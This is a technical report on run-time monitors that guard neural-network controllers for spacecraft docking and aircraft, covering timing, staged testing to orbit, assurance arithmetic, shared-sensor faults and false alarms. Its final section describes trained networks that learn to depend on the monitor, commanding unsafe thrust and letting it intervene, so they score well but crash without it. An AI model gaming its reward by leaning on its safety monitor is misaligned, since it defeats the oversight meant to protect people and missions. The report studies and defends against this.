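The US Air Force Research Laboratory extended the approach in a three-year programme on satellites that inspect or dock with other spacecraft. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven constraints for the monitor. Besides limits on collisions and speed, these include limits on temperature and battery charge, keeping sensors pointed away from the Sun, and avoiding a collision if the thrusters fail. A filter enforces most of the constraints together. The team used switching for those that don't fit the filter's mathematics, such as a limit on total fuel.

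The calculations were fast enough for flight. On commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, the networks and most versions of the monitor took well under 2 milliseconds in the worst case, while a controller that runs ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for each cycle. The results don't cover radiation-hardened processors, which survive best in space but are often a decade or more behind ordinary ones.

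The monitor also needed less time when the network's commands were already safe. Timing tests with a network that issues mostly safe commands may therefore miss the longest calculations, which occur when the commands need the most correction. Developers should repeat the tests with a network designed to issue dangerous commands.

The team then flew drones whose movements imitated those of satellites. Measurements from the drones fed back into the controller, and the system kept to its task and its safety limits despite disturbances. This is useful evidence about noise and timing, but a drone can't reproduce every feature of orbital flight. The team has not yet evaluated the interface that lets operators turn constraints off and change their priority during a mission. A mistaken setting could remove a protection that the safety case relies on.

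### Testing in stages up to orbit

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes how to bring such a controller to orbit. Testing begins with simple simulations and moves to detailed ones. The team next runs the flight processor against a simulator, then adds real sensors, actuators or control boards. Robots or drones can imitate the spacecraft's motion before the flight. At every stage the controller's commands affect its next inputs, unlike in a trial where the network only makes proposals.

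They applied most of this sequence to a small satellite whose network chose where to point a sensor. The satellite had to keep the sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. They ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with the attitude-control hardware. They skipped the robotic stage because the network did not process sensor images.

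The processor tests exposed an error in the calculation of the pointing commands and showed that the commands came too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres. Either fault could have spoiled a flight. But 18 tests are too few to establish a failure rate. Even if all 18 had been independent, successful and run on the same version, they would only support an upper limit of about 15% on the failure rate.

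In orbit, the satellite moved much as the ground tests had indicated, with attitude differences typically below 5 degrees. The team ran the comparison simulations after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, so the agreement shows that the models were accurate for this flight, not that anyone had predicted the motion beforehand.

A separate program used the network's internal values to estimate how well the network would perform. Its estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite left its 30-degree pointing limit at about 1,250 seconds. A warning of nearly six minutes is encouraging, but it comes from one event, during which the satellite was turning away from the Sun as intended. If the Sun comes within 15 degrees of the target direction, the satellite can't both avoid the Sun and stay within its pointing limit, so a warning may reflect a conflict in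 the task rather than a fault in the network.

The framework includes run-time assurance, but Hobbs and colleagues leave the evaluation of its performance for future work. The flight therefore provides a good deal of evidence about the network but almost none about how well a monitor protects a satellite in orbit. This network output directions, and other software set the individual wheel commands, so a monitor with access only to those directions can't directly control torque or rotation speed and tends to intervene more than necessary.

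### Whether the monitor can carry the higher assurance level

Developers would like to give the monitor and backup a high design assurance level and the network a lower one. The docking limit partly supports this. If the monitor enforces the limit correctly, the spacecraft can stop in time whatever the network commands. Retraining the network doesn't change the proof, so engineers don't have to repeat it.

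Simple arithmetic also makes the division attractive. Suppose the network issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails to stop one such command in a million. If these failures are independent, the combined rate is

0.001 × 0.000001 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

That meets the usual limit for a critical flight function. To show by testing alone that the monitor is reliable enough, engineers need about 3 million successful interventions, which a simulator can supply. Testing the network without a monitor to the same limit would take 3 billion hours.

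But the result also depends on the network. If it issued a dangerous command every hour, the combined rate would be 1,000 times higher. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say in their tutorial that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. EASA also does not lower the network's level just because a monitor surrounds it, so the applicant has to show that the protection works in the cases below.

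### When there is no safe backup

The strongest reason for using a neural controller is that it can adapt to damage, but a monitor that then switches to a backup can cause a loss of control. If damage leaves the unstable toy aircraft's elevator with 30% of its effect, a backup with a gain of 0.5 lets the pitch error grow by 5% at each reading. A network that has adapted by raising its gain to 2 shrinks the error by 40% at each reading, so switching to the backup would remove the only controller that can fly the aircraft.

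In that situation the network itself performs the critical function, even if the monitor has a high assurance level. The developer has to provide a backup that can handle the damage, assure the network to the higher level, or exclude the condition from the operating domain, which gives up the benefit that justified using the network.

Stopping is not always a complete backup for a spacecraft either. Under the usual simplified equations for relative motion in orbit, a spacecraft that stops 10 metres above its target and shuts off its thrusters drifts about 380 metres away over the next orbit. The tutorial suggests waiting instead directly ahead of or behind the target on the same orbit, or on an ellipse around the target that the spacecraft can follow without using fuel. In practice, disturbances eventually push the spacecraft off either position or path, so the backup still needs enough fuel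 to correct for them.

### When the monitor shares the network's sensors

Suppose the range sensor reads 10 metres when the true distance is 7. The monitor permits 1 m/s, although the true limit is 0.84 m/s. At 1 m/s, the spacecraft hits its target at 0.55 m/s even with perfect software and full braking from that moment. The network and the monitor both fail because they use the same incorrect sensor reading.

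This changes the earlier arithmetic completely. If just 1% of the network's dangerous commands come from a fault that also misleads the monitor, the combined rate is at least

0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

which is 10,000 times the intended limit. More testing of the monitor's code would not reveal the problem if every test supplied correct sensor readings.

In the planned wingman test, the network and both monitors receive the same position reports. Checking reports against recent history would catch a sudden jump of 3 metres but might miss an error that grows over several minutes. The safety pilot can check independently by looking out of the window. An uncrewed vehicle needs a second sensor that works on a different principle, and the monitor should use the more cautious reading. In the docking example, readings of 7 and 10 metres would then give the correct limit of 0.84 m/s.

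Clocks, power supplies and software libraries shared by the monitor and the network create the same difficulty, because one failure can affect both. The reviewer should trace each of the monitor's inputs back to its source and identify any single failure that would also affect the network.

### When interventions ruin the mission

A monitor with too large a safety margin can prevent a spacecraft from docking. The earlier docking study allowed a contact speed of 0.2 m/s. Suppose the monitor's design allows for an error of 0.05 m/s in the speed reading and for full forward thrust during a three-second delay, which adds 0.15 m/s. These add up to 0.2 m/s, so no speed above zero is acceptable near the target. A monitor that tracks commands already on their way and blocks forward thrust close to the target would need a smaller margin.

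False alarms can also use up propellant. If each one stops the spacecraft from 0.7 m/s and it must then regain that speed, the interruption requires 1.4 m/s of speed change. A spacecraft carrying enough propellant for 14 m/s has none left after ten such interruptions. Some designs keep the backup in control until the vehicle meets a release condition, which prevents rapid switching back and forth but makes the interruption from each false alarm longer.

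Hobbs and colleagues count a failed mission as one of the five accidents in the wingman analysis, partly because repeating a flight exposes pilots to further risk. Developers should therefore report how often the monitor intervenes in normal operation, how long each intervention lasts and how many missions still succeed. A low intervention rate can also mean that the monitor's thresholds are too loose.

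### When the network comes to rely on the monitor

Developers often use the monitor during training to keep the network out of dangerous states. In the spacecraft programme, Hobbs and colleagues found that this can produce networks that behave safely and successfully. But unless the reward also penalises interventions, the networks learn to rely on the monitor in risky states instead of acting safely themselves.

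The docking example shows why. Suppose the spacecraft starts from rest 10 metres from the target, and the reward depends only on how quickly it arrives. The fastest safe approach accelerates for the first 5 metres, brakes for the rest and takes 28.3 seconds. One network learns to accelerate and then brake. Another commands full forward thrust throughout, and the monitor overrides it and brakes from the halfway point. Both arrive in 28.3 seconds and earn the same reward, but with the monitor disconnected, the second network hits the target at 1 m/s.

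A penalty of one point for each second of intervention distinguishes the careful network from the dependent one. The careful network loses 28.3 points for time, while the dependent one loses about 42.4. The developer still has to check the result, because if the penalty is small, the network may lose fewer points by relying on intervention than by flying cautiously.

Dependence also undermines the case for a lower assurance level. The earlier calculation assumed that the monitor would have to stop a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, but a network that depends on the monitor needs it to do so on every docking. With one docking every ten hours, the monitor would have to be 100 times as reliable to achieve the same combined rate.

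If tests with the monitor connected record only the spacecraft's path, they can't distinguish the two networks. The developer should log both the network's original commands and those that reached the thrusters, then repeat the flights in simulation with the monitor disconnected and count the violations. The wingman plan would allow a direct comparison, since it includes flights with one network trained with the monitor and another trained without it. Training behind a monitor may never have included states beyond the monitor's limits, so some test flights should also start in those states.
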